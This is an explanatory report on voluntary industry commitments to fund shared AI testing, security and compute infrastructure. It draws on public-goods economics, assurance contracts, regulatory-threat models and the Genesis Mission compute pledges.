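# Voluntary industry commitments to build shared AI computing and safety infrastructure

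## What firms are being asked to build together, and what "voluntary" means

Voluntary industry commitments to build shared AI computing and safety infrastructure are joint promises by competing companies. For example, if six companies that train AI models promise to pay for a testing centre they will all use, they have to agree on where it will be, who will run it, how large it will be and how much each will pay. A company that promises only to test its own models before release can do so with its own staff and machines, without anyone else's agreement. It is an open question whether rivals can build something large together quickly when no law requires them to.

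AI firms often make promises that each can keep alone. OpenAI, for example, has signed agreements with four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), who will examine its models inside OpenAI's laboratories (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Joint commitments need not produce anything shared either. Six firms signed the White House accord of September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), but each is to hire its own auditor (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan more similar to the six-company centre. They hope to launch a joint standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

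In this report, a voluntary commitment is a firm's public promise that no law requires and no court will enforce. A contract doesn't count, even if the firm signs it freely, because a court can enforce it. Shared infrastructure is a facility, fund, service or body that several firms pay for and that others besides the payer can use. The firms are mostly frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, and the chip and cloud companies that supply them. The resource they have most of is compute, the computing power used to train, run or test AI models, usually counted in chip-hours or operations. A joint vehicle is a company, consortium or fund that several competitors set up and pay for to do one task.

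### What there is to build

Six things come up repeatedly as candidates for joint building.

- Computing power for outside researchers lets university and non-profit teams run experiments on large models that their own budgets would not cover.
- A secured data centre holds a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, and that a thief could copy and run) where authorised people can work on them and others cannot get at them.
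- A testing facility gives examiners who do not work for the developer the machines, staff and test sets to look for dangerous abilities and failures.
- Tools for verifying agreements allow one party to check that another is keeping, say, a limit on the size of its training runs, without seeing its trade secrets.
- A pooled research fund collects money from several firms and leaves the choice of projects to someone other than the firms' own research managers.
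- An incident-reporting system gathers accounts of accidents and near misses from every participant and passes the warnings on.

These projects differ widely in how hard they are to start. An incident-reporting system needs a small staff, a server and confidentiality rules, while a secured data centre needs land, electricity and a great many chips. They also differ in whether the builders can exclude a firm that has not paid. A testing centre can turn such a firm away, but a warning about a newly found failure is much harder to keep from the rest of the industry, and the public benefits from it too. This makes a reporting system close to a public good, which benefits everyone once it exists, whether or not they paid. Public goods are prone to free-riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving its cost to others.

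Governments already do part of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before release and has more than £15 million in grant funding for research. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models*). The three firms behind the standards body have yet to settle whether a jointly funded testing centre should add to this public testing or do something else.

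### From free promise to order

"Voluntary" covers a range, and it helps to lay the range out by what happens to a firm that does not deliver.

The least binding commitment is a unilateral promise. Nvidia has pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to UK safety researchers, and EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that the support is computing capacity, not grant money. Instead of cash, other firms give compute credits, which let recipients use a company's computers or models up to a stated monetary value. Unless such a pledge later becomes a contract, researchers who received only half of it could complain but would have no legal claim, and the firm would risk little beyond its reputation.

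A joint promise adds the other signatories as an audience. Ten AI companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, have joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits the firms to some independent testing and to early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that Google and Meta had not signed and that nobody had made clear how the commitments would be enforced. Peers can complain about a laggard, but they may also take its slackness as permission. One way to stiffen a joint promise is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others pledge too and that is otherwise cancelled or refunded. It removes the fear of paying alone. (It also moves the arrangement towards contract, since somebody has to hold the money.)

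Firms also make voluntary promises under regulatory threat, when a binding rule or order may follow if voluntary action falls short. Such a threat is part of the planned standards body's history. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relaying The Information's sources, describes the White House telling Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement among themselves before the government involved itself further. But a threat works only to the extent that firms believe it, and this one looks weak. By the same account, a draft executive order had stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House was not pressing for new AI rules. Voluntary promises can also make regulation less likely. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, left open whether the commitments seven companies made at the White House in 2023 would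 prepare the way for regulation or block it.

Public money makes commitments easier to enforce, because the funder can attach terms and stop paying. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 awards sharing up to $5 billion under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science. By Skinner's (2026) count, companies lead 19 of those projects; universities and national laboratories lead nearly all the rest. A government can also offer a purchase guarantee, which is an advance promise to buy a product if a firm delivers it to specification. In both cases the firm chooses to take part, but it then has specific obligations.

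The least voluntary arrangement is a government order backed by penalties. The US already has a law for this, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prioritise purchase orders, finance production and approve cooperation between firms for national defence. Its best-known instrument is the priority rating, which the government puts on a purchase order to oblige the supplier to fill it before unrated ones.

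How voluntary an arrangement is depends on whether a firm that withdrew would lose money, face a penalty or merely have to explain itself. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the US centre in May 2026 that let it test models before release. A signed agreement looks firmer than a press statement, but the formality of the document is a poor guide to the consequences of withdrawing.

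Most real programmes combine several of these. The Genesis Mission, for example, began with an executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports the federal funding, and the Department of Energy (2026) reports more than $800 million in commitments from partners, in the form of compute, credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. That is roughly six federal dollars for each dollar's worth of partner commitments. The partners' share is voluntary, but it isn't evidence of what firms do unprompted, because they were joining a programme with a large budget and presidential backing.

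These arrangements are mixed because each lacks something another has. Firms can make a promise quickly, but they can also drop it easily. Public funding specifies what the firm owes, but a legislature has to approve the money first. An order requires legal authority and an official who knows exactly what to order, which is difficult when nobody has built it yet. Competitors who cooperate may also need protection from antitrust law. One form of protection is a Section 708 agreement, a hybrid in which the government approves an agreement between firms under the Defense Production Act, giving participants a defence against antitrust claims. OpenAI's four evaluators are an example of mixing within one company. OpenAI chose them itself, cited its commitments under the White House accord, and announced them around the time California sued it over safety failures.

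### What time pressure does

AI safety work is urgent, so delay in a joint project can defeat its purpose. The delay has two sources.

Bargaining is one reason shared projects take time. The working group of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had met several times since July 2026, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In late September the group was still discussing who might lead the body, which firms it would cover and whether it would run tests itself. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the firms had first wanted federal oversight and changed course when that plan stalled. Even if the body opens on the hoped-for date, three willing companies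 will have needed about five months to set up an organisation that requires no construction.

Joint bodies can start quickly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for sharing safety practices, five days after the 2023 White House announcement. But they had presumably been talking beforehand, and a forum for sharing practices gives members little to disagree about. Members of a joint testing centre would also have to agree on how to divide its costs. Equal shares would burden the smallest member most, while shares in proportion to computing power would require each firm to tell its rivals how much it has. Whatever the rule, some firm would prefer a different one, and it could delay paying by prolonging the talks.

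The other source of delay is construction, which more money can speed up only to a point. Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). This example covers one company in one quarter and does not establish how long a data centre takes to build, but it shows that even a very rich buyer can have to wait for equipment. A new joint centre would have to find its chips and power in the same market.

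If, for example, talks take six months and building takes two years, a testing centre will open thirty months after the companies announce it. By then, the models that prompted the announcement will have been in use for a long time, and the centre will have missed its chance to examine them before release. Their successors may need different tests and much larger machines.

### The money on each side

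Money is not the main obstacle. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 at $720–740 billion, and *AI capex boom* (Business Standard, 2026) puts it at close to $750 billion. On public funding, the UK's science ministry has published the AI Security Institute's budget to 2030 (DSIT, 2025), and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the allocation for the American centre, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

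| Spender | Yearly amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion (2026) | Fitzgerald |
| Google | $195–205 billion (2026) | Fitzgerald |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion (2026) | Fitzgerald |
| Meta | $135–145 billion (2026) | Fitzgerald |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million (2025/26), then £60 million | DSIT |
| US testing centre | $10 million | AP |

AP puts the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, which makes the UK budget roughly $80 million a year. The four companies' capital spending averages about $82 million an hour, so they spend the UK institute's yearly budget in about an hour and the US centre's in a little over seven minutes. NIST's *budget updates and discussion* (2026) shows a US government request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, which the companies would spend in about twenty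 minutes.

The comparison is loose. Capital spending buys buildings and equipment, while a testing institute also has to pay for staff and research grants, and the company totals include spending on things other than AI. The biggest spenders are also not always the firms making safety promises. Of the four, only Google and Meta signed the White House accord, and the total excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and Amazon also all reported negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Still, the gap would remain even after large corrections. One-thousandth of the four companies' spending would pay for the UK institute about nine times over. That figure doesn't show whether the companies would be willing to pay, or how long it would take to turn the money into a working facility.

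### Three measures

Large headline sums are poor evidence of results, so three measures are useful for comparing programmes. The delivery rate is what a firm or group handed over or built by a given date, divided by what it had pledged for that date. Additionality is the part of a contribution that would not have been made without the commitment. The time from announcement to first use runs from the public promise to the day an outside user or a member firm first does real work with the infrastructure.

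Suppose six companies announce in January 2027 that each will pay $50 million towards a testing centre by the end of 2028. By then, five have paid in full and one has paid nothing, so the delivery rate is $250 million out of $300 million, or 83%. However, two of the five each raised $30 million of their share by ending safety grants they would otherwise have continued. That $60 million was not new safety funding, so the additional contribution is $190 million. The centre runs its first test in July 2029, thirty months after the announcement. Measured in working centres instead of dollars, the delivery rate at the end of 2028 is zero, so it matters to say what is being counted.

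Each measure has a weakness. Calculating a delivery rate requires a pledge with payment dates. Nvidia's $250 million averages $50 million a year, but a donor could leave most of a five-year pledge until the fifth year without breaking it. Additionality depends on what would have happened without the pledge, which nobody can observe, so the evidence is usually indirect, such as what the firm gave before its pledge or what similar firms gave without making one. The time to first use is the easiest to establish, but perhaps the measure that firms have least reason to publish. It should be counted from the announcement rather than the first payment, because a legislature or another funder may hold back once it hears that industry is dealing with the problem.

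## Why firms contribute, and why they hold back

In a simplified version of the testing-centre example, the six companies are equal in every respect. Each dollar that one of them puts into joint safety work produces $2 of benefit, such as fewer accidents and more trust from customers, and all six share that benefit equally, whoever paid. If every firm puts in $1, every firm gets back $2. But a firm gets back only a sixth of the $2 that its own dollar produces, or about 33 cents, so it loses about 67 cents by contributing, whether or not the other five pay. It therefore gives nothing, and the other five reason the same way, so none of them gets the $2.

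All six firms could sincerely believe that the project is worth twice its cost and still not pay for it, so a company's public support for a project is weak evidence that it will contribute money. The incentive to contribute is even weaker if some of the benefit goes to people outside the industry, as much of the benefit of AI safety work presumably does. If the public receives half of the $2 in benefits from each dollar spent, a firm's return on its dollar falls to 17 cents.

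The result changes if one firm gains much more than the others. Suppose it has most of the customers, and so receives 60% of the $2. Each dollar it spends now returns $1.20, so it will contribute even if the other five firms don't. Those five each get 16 cents for every dollar it spends. The economist Mancur Olson described this case in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and pointed out that the large member of such a group bears a disproportionate share of the cost.

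A dominant firm still stops paying too early. Returns usually fall as a project grows, and this firm will stop once an extra dollar produces less than $1.67 in total, because its 60% share of $1.67 is $1. It won't fund work that would produce $1.50 per dollar, although the industry as a whole would profit from it. It's also unclear whether AI has a firm in this position, since several developers compete closely at the frontier.

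### Locked doors and weak links

A testing centre can deny access to firms that don't help pay for it. Suppose it costs $180 million, the six firms pay $30 million each, and access is worth $50 million to each of them. A firm that refuses to pay gets no access, so each firm has a reason to pay its $30 million. This removes the free-riding problem, at least among firms that want access.

Exclusion is awkward for safety work, though, because the firm that declines to pay may be the one whose models most need testing. If the centre turns it away, its models are released untested and everyone bears the risk. If the centre tests them anyway, the other firms will have less reason to pay. Access is also worth $50 million only if somebody, such as a large customer, an insurer or a government, treats tested and untested models differently.

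Some shared goods are only as strong as the weakest contribution to them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called these "weakest-link" goods and gave the example of a low-lying island where each landowner maintains the sea wall along his own plot, and the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Protecting AI models from theft is somewhat like this. If six firms hold models with similar dangerous abilities, a thief can get those abilities by stealing the worst-guarded model.

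Suppose a unit of security costs a firm $1 million, and every firm in the industry gains $2 million for each unit that the least secure firm has. If five firms have ten units each, the sixth does best to match them. Cutting back to nine would save it $1 million but lose it $2 million, so it has no reason to free-ride. But if the five expect the sixth to stop at three, they will cut back to three as well, because anything they spend above that is wasted. Any common level, including zero, can sustain itself this way, and what each firm does depends on how much security it expects the others to have.

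This gives careful firms two good reasons to take an interest in other firms' security. They need to know what the others are doing, which is part of the case for inspecting one another, as nuclear operators do. They may also want to pay for a laggard's security. Raising the lowest firm from three units to four costs $1 million and is worth $2 million to each of the six, so any one of them would gain even if it paid the full amount. A firm that values security at less than it costs, perhaps a newcomer with no reputation to lose, is a harder problem. It won't spend on security itself, and if it is careless in how it operates, money from other firms may not help much.

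### Paying only if the others pay

A firm may hold back because it expects the others to build the project without it, or because it fears that they won't build it at all and its own money will be lost. Tabarrok (1998) separates these motives in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, using the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A resident who works on the dike alone wastes effort worth 100. If everyone works, each gains 900, but a resident who stays at home while the others build it gains 950.

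In Tabarrok's story, the mayor can announce that work will start only if enough people turn up. Nobody then risks the 100, but staying at home is still worth an extra 50. In the strictest form of assurance contract, the mayor announces that work will start only if everyone agrees. Anyone who stays at home then causes a flood and no longer gets the extra 50.

A $6 billion project, such as a large secured data centre, might be worth $2 billion to each of six firms. Each firm could pledge $1 billion, with an independent agent refunding every pledge unless all six sign. If the other five have signed, the sixth makes a net gain of $1 billion by signing. If it refuses, the project does not go ahead and it gains nothing. No firm therefore has a reason to withdraw while the others stay in.

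Nobody signing is as stable an outcome as everyone signing. If a firm expects even one other to refuse, its own signature changes nothing. Six firms can say yes or no in 64 combinations. In 58 of those, no firm could do better by changing its answer alone, but the project goes ahead in only one of those 58. Tabarrok then adds a small cost of signing, which for a company would be legal fees and a good deal of the board's time. With that cost, the only stable outcomes are that everyone signs or nobody does. A firm that expects failure now loses a little by signing, which gives it a reason to refuse.

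How serious this is depends on how many parties must cooperate. David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow, because each would see that the project fails without him, but that a thousand people never could. Tabarrok (2017), in *Making Markets Work Better*, quotes Hume's argument to reject it. Six frontier developers are much closer in number to the two neighbours than to the thousand, and their chief executives can talk to each other directly. Talking doesn't bind the firms, but it can convince them that the project will succeed when they had expected it to fail.

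Requiring all six firms to sign has a drawback that the simple model leaves out. Because any one firm can cancel the $6 billion project by refusing, each can ask for a discount. The organisers could protect themselves by requiring only five signatures, at $1.2 billion each. Each firm that signs then gains $0.8 billion, while the one left outside gains the full $2 billion (unless the centre can exclude it). This arrangement is still stable once five firms have signed, since each knows that the project fails without it. But every firm would rather be the one that stays out, so all six may wait months for the others to sign.

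Tabarrok's own remedy is the dominant assurance contract. A sponsor offers the same deal and adds that, if too few firms sign, every firm that did sign gets its money back plus a bonus. With a bonus of $20 million, the choices look like this:

| What the other five do | Firm signs | Firm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All five sign | gains $1 billion | gains nothing |
| At least one refuses, ordinary refund | gains nothing | gains nothing |
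| At least one refuses, refund plus bonus | gains $20 million | gains nothing |

With the bonus, signing is a firm's best choice whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. A firm can sign even if it fully expects its rivals to refuse. Since all six reason this way, all six sign and the sponsor never pays. If one firm refused, the sponsor would owe $100 million to the other five. In Tabarrok's model, the bonus can be tiny, and the sponsor is an entrepreneur who can charge each firm just under $2 billion and keep almost all the gain. He expects competition between sponsors to push the price down towards cost. A foundation or a government could also be the sponsor, without seeking a profit.

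The weak point is the $2 billion valuation. A firm that privately values the project at $0.8 billion will not pay $1 billion for it, with or without a bonus, and the sponsor may not know that such a firm is among the six. Tabarrok analyzes a case where each person's valuation is private and can be anything from zero to a maximum. The most profitable contract then requires signatures from about half the group, and it succeeds only half the time, even when building costs nothing. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* makes a related objection, that such contracts raise little money when it is hard to find many people who value the good above some known floor. With six firms, a sponsor can study each one, though each has a reason to understate what it would pay.

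The laboratory evidence on refund bonuses is encouraging but comes from an interested party. Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports that the bonuses worked in experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. Laboratory experiments can reasonably test whether people understand the incentive, but they can't show whether a company would stake a billion dollars on it or whether a sponsor could convince six rivals that the bonus money exists.

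### Paying to keep the government away

Firms also contribute to avoid regulation that they expect would cost them more. Suppose regulation would cost a firm R and will arrive with probability p unless the firm acts. The firm expects to lose p times R, so it will accept any smaller voluntary cost. If R is $500 million and p is 30%, the firm will pay up to $150 million to prevent the regulation. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, built the best-known model of this kind for polluters facing possible legislation.

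The inequality also limits how much the firm will contribute voluntarily. To get $400 million of voluntary work from this firm, a government has to make regulation at least 80% likely, and by then it has done most of the political work needed to regulate.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), the threat of regulation comes from citizens, who have to spend time and money to get a law passed. Suppose strict rules would be worth $100 million to them and the campaign would cost $30 million. They will campaign only if voluntary action gives them less than $70 million worth of protection, so the industry has a reason to provide about that much and no more. The paper includes some evidence from real firms, which reduced their releases of toxic chemicals where membership of conservation groups rose. The economists take rising membership as a sign of a growing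 threat.

Innes and Sam (2008) found a similar pattern in 33/50, a voluntary American programme for cutting toxic releases. More than 1,200 companies joined, and companies were more likely to join where there were more environmentalists. The programme officially offered members no relief from inspections and did not threaten non-members with extra scrutiny. The result fits the threat model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that managers care what their neighbours and customers think.

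A firm can also reduce p by lobbying. Glachant (2004) models a legislature that is open to lobbying and a voluntary agreement that no court will enforce. The agreement never achieves the best level of protection for society, but it sometimes does better than the law that the lobbied legislature would have passed. If public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia helped to stall the executive order on AI, those two companies reduced p without paying for any safety work.

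It's also uncertain whether voluntary action reduces p at all. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found experimentally that fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less supportive of strict environmental rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much less evidence of this in two experiments with more than 2,800 people. Learning about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws, and learning about Walmart's efforts to protect bees raised support for insecticide rules by about 3 points out of 100. When Kim, Macey and Underhill repeated the 2018 test of an industry-wide effort, they found no effect in the full sample and a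 fall of less than two points among participants who passed a check on the experimental manipulation.

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that two effects roughly cancel. People who heard about Walmart's efforts thought the problem was already being fixed, which reduced their support for a law, but they also thought the company was less likely to fight one, which increased their support. The newer study gives good reason to doubt that AI pledges do much to reduce public support for a law. It did not test officials or activists, so it leaves open the finding about them, and a company hoping to avoid an executive order probably cares more about officials than about voters.

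Even if voluntary action works, avoiding regulation is itself a public good for the industry. Suppose each of the six firms faces the same 30% chance of losing $500 million, and a joint programme costing $300 million, or $50 million each, would remove the threat. Each firm would then spend $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $150 million. But if each firm's contribution lowers the probability by five percentage points, its $50 million saves it only $25 million, while saving the other five $125 million between them. No firm gains by contributing on its own, even though the same threat looked strong enough to persuade a firm that faced it alone.

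The government can fix this in two ways. It can threaten to regulate unless all six firms join. If a firm expects the others to join, its own decision then determines whether regulation follows, so it compares $50 million with the full $150 million. But, as with the assurance contract, a firm that expects another to refuse has no reason to pay. Alternatively, the government can regulate only the companies that stay outside the programme. Each firm then faces the same comparison whatever the others do. The oil industry's containment company operated alongside a requirement of roughly this kind. Rewards for individual participants can have the same effect. According to Innes and Sam, a later American environmental programme called Performance Track gave its participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and quicker reviews.

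A threat against a whole industry can work even if some firms free-ride. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning $100. The regulator wants total emissions cut from 20 to 16 and will impose a tax if the firms don't make the cut voluntarily. If they share the cut, each earns $96. If one does nothing, it still earns $100, while the other makes the whole cut and earns $84. Under the tax, each would earn $64, so a firm is better off making the whole cut alone than letting the tax take effect.

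Sharing is not stable here, because either firm can earn $100 instead of $96 by dropping out. But the other firm still earns more by continuing alone ($84) than by dropping out too ($64), so the industry meets the target. Dawson and Segerson show more generally that the voluntary approach succeeds even though some firms free-ride. Free-riding does waste money, because one deep cut costs more than two shallow ones. The two firms earn $184 together, where an even split would have given them $192.

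That result depends on conditions that AI firms don't currently face. The regulator in the model announces an exact target and a tax that is certain to follow if the target is missed, so the remaining firm knows that its effort decides whether the tax is imposed. AI safety has no agreed unit like a ton of emissions, and a developer would have trouble knowing how much testing is enough to avoid federal regulation. Even in the model, a tougher target of 12 units makes doing nothing a stable outcome for both firms, because a firm left to meet it alone earns $36 with or without the tax. Dawson and Segerson also quote a 1997 European survey which found that small and medium-sized companies were especially prone to free-riding on agreements made through trade associations, and that this could endanger the whole agreement.

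### Punishing free-riders in a laboratory

Perhaps a firm's peers will penalise it for holding back if governments don't. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this on 112 students at the University of Zurich. They put the students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so it produced 1.6 tokens in total but returned only 0.4 to the giver, close to the 33 cents in the six-firm example.

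Every student played ten rounds like this and ten with an extra step, in which they saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. One punishment point cost the punisher one token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. Further points cost progressively more, up to 30 tokens for ten. Some students stayed with the same three partners throughout, while others joined a new group every round. A purely selfish player would never pay to punish anyone, at least in the final round, so standard theory predicted the extra step would make no difference.

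It made a very large difference. These are the average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens:

| Groups | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same partners every round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New partners every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Among students with fixed partners, 53% gave nothing in the last round when they could not punish each other, and 82.5% gave everything in the last round when they could. Students mainly punished people who gave less than the group average, and punished them more heavily the further they fell short. In the fixed groups, 89% of students who were punished for holding something back gave more in the next round.

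Punishment reduced earnings at first because both the punisher and the punished lost tokens. The fixed groups earned less with punishment than without it until the fourth round, and the changing groups earned less until the last two. By the final round, the fixed groups were about 20% better off with punishment. The early loss matters for an industry in a hurry, although a laboratory round lasts minutes and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for companies.

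In the rounds without punishment, students often began generously and then gave less and less. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute this kind of decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but prefer to give slightly less than the others. This lowers contributions in one round, which leads people to give even less in the next. A joint fund that relies on new contributions every year could shrink in the same way, even if no member decides to leave.

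Companies differ from these students in ways that mostly make punishment harder. The students saw exact contributions, while a firm that contributes compute credits can value them generously. The students never learned who had punished them, so they could not retaliate against the right person. An AI company would know which firms had criticised it or voted to expel it from a joint body, and it might be their customer or supplier. Anger also seems to have been part of the students' motive for punishing. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in an earlier version of *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, reported that free-riding provoked strong negative emotions in cooperators. Executives get angry too, but they have to justify an expensive punishment to a board.

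One difference may make cooperation easier for companies than it was for the students. The students knew that the game would end after ten rounds, and the design stopped them from building individual reputations. Companies know who they are dealing with and have no fixed end to their dealings, so even a selfish firm has some reason to behave well now to get cooperation later. It is reasonable to expect visible contributions and a penalty that is cheap to impose to help companies cooperate, as they helped the students, but the size of the effect in Zurich is a poor guide to its size among companies.

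### The extra cost of a race

A $1 contribution can cost a firm more than $1 if the firm is racing to release its next model. Chips are scarce, so a developer that lends some to a joint centre may finish its next training run later and lose customers to a rival that lent none.

The $6 billion project is worth $2 billion to each firm, and each pays $1 billion. If the lost ground costs a firm another $1.2 billion, it loses $0.2 billion by signing and refuses even when it is certain that the other five will sign. A refund doesn't help, because the firm loses money when the project succeeds.

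Some of this cost disappears if all six firms contribute at the same time. Suppose that $0.9 billion of the $1.2 billion would come from customers lost to the other five firms, and $0.3 billion from customers lost to companies outside the agreement. If all six give up the same amount of computing power at once, they lose no customers to each other, so the total cost falls to $1.3 billion and signing pays again. This advantage of joint commitments over unilateral ones shrinks as the outsiders get stronger. If they could take $1.1 billion of business instead of $0.3 billion, the firm would again refuse to sign.

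Firms would still argue about what counts as "the same amount", much as they would about how to divide a testing centre's costs. Even if each firm gave up the same percentage of its chips, the leading firm might object that it was giving up the most chips, and a firm that was behind might object that a delay hurt it more.

A race changes the benefits of contributing as well as the costs, because each firm must also consider what its rivals gain. In the example that opened this section, a firm that contributes $1 alone loses 67 cents while each rival gains 33, so it falls a dollar behind each of them. Even the dominant firm, with 60% of the benefit, gains only 20 cents on its dollar, while each rival gains 16. How much this matters depends on what the money buys. A warning about a dangerous failure probably does little for a rival's sales. A testing method that also makes models more reliable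 could help a rival win customers, so a firm that has developed one has a commercial reason not to share it.

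## Donated computing power

AI companies have promised outsiders a great deal of computing power, even though they can't use lent chips themselves or rent them to customers. On 8 October 2026, eleven technology companies pledged AI tools and compute credits worth a combined $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, the federal programme to apply AI to science.

After a company announces the value of a donation of computing power, somebody decides which projects get a share. Researchers then use some or all of what they receive, and some of their work succeeds. The announced value is an upper limit on the computing power that projects receive and use, and most of the public evidence about the Genesis Mission covers only that value.

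### What the eleven companies promised

MeriTalk lists all the sums, and a few of the companies have said how long they will take to deliver.

| Company | Pledge | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | five years |
| AMD | $500 million | not given |
| OpenAI | $200 million | not given |
| Anthropic | $150 million | three years |
| Google | $150 million | not given |
| AMP and Emerald AI | $100 million each | not given |
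| Amazon Web Services | $50 million | three years, if this is its new credit programme |
| Armada, Crusoe and Micron | $50 million each | not given |

None of this is cash. The Vanguard USA points out that the White House fact sheet has no delivery schedule, no split among the agencies and no explanation of how the dollar values were calculated. More than 15 agencies are supposed to benefit, so an agency planning next year's research can't tell whether to expect $5 million of computing or $200 million. It's also unclear what some of the pledges consist of. Micron makes memory chips and doesn't run a public cloud, so its $50 million could be hardware, engineers' time or credits bought from another company.

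Nvidia's $1 billion is spread over five years, an average of $200 million a year. CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI* reports that Anthropic's $150 million is spread over three years. That averages $50 million a year. If the Energy Department's national laboratories got all of Anthropic's credits, their 40,000 scientists and engineers would have about $100 each per month. They will get less because NASA, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies are also due to receive credits.

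Nvidia's pledge is broader than the White House total suggests. NVIDIA (2026) describes "commitments valued at $1 billion" for university research, investments in quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government. The cloud providers are Nvidia's customers, and an investment in quantum computing might buy Nvidia a stake in a company. Either could help American science, but neither is obviously a compute credit that a federal researcher can use. According to Lilly (2026), the company has not published an itemised breakdown. Nvidia's pledge makes up 42% of the $2.4 billion total, so the value of the whole package depends heavily on what Nvidia decides to count.

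Some of the $2.4 billion pledged in October was probably not new. The Department of Energy had already announced more than $800 million of partner commitments in July. If the October pledges had all been new, the total would have been more than $3.2 billion. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) gives a total of $2.5 billion from 70 partners in December. Unless the government changed how it counted, at least $700 million of the October figure was already in the July figure.

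Google's and Amazon's October pledges may include support they had already announced. *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) reports that Google announced $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits in July. (Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model processes, and companies charge by the token.) If Google's October pledge of $150 million includes that $40 million, $110 million of it was new. In February, Amazon offered up to $50 million in credits for Genesis work, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AWS Launches 2 Federal Credit Programs* (2026), and in October it announced a new science accelerator of the same size. Amazon's contribution to the October total was either entirely new or eight months old, depending on which programme the White House counted.

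### What has arrived

The companies had been involved for almost a year by October. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* reports that 24 of them signed memorandums of understanding in December 2025. They had not yet attached public sums to the programme. Companies can sign such a memorandum within weeks because it commits them to very little.

By late 2026, officials were still reporting pledges rather than deliveries. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop about its growing membership and its progress, and the resulting article, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, gives the industry contribution as $2.5 billion "committed". Neither he nor Nvidia published the number of chip-hours used or credits spent, so nobody outside the programme can calculate a delivery rate, even for the first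 few months. Two months is too soon to fault a five-year pledge for this, but the July commitments and Amazon's February programme have had longer.

Nvidia says it takes part in more than 170 first-phase projects and in all 14 second-phase challenges. One of its executives described a project with Argonne National Laboratory that cuts work on materials simulations, data collection and reporting from weeks to days. These examples show that researchers are using Nvidia's help, but not how much of that help came out of the $1 billion, since the company has worked with the national laboratories for two decades.

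Demand far exceeds what the programme can meet. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports more than 5,000 proposals and 297 projects, so about one proposal in seventeen went ahead. Those teams were applying for federal money as well as computing, and some of the proposals were presumably weak. Still, Gil said that funding limited the mission. Computing credits don't pay researchers' salaries, and somebody has to clean and organise old laboratory data before a model can learn from it, which Gil said still needed a huge amount of effort. Without usable data, a team with plenty of credits will leave most of them unspent.

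### Following $50 million

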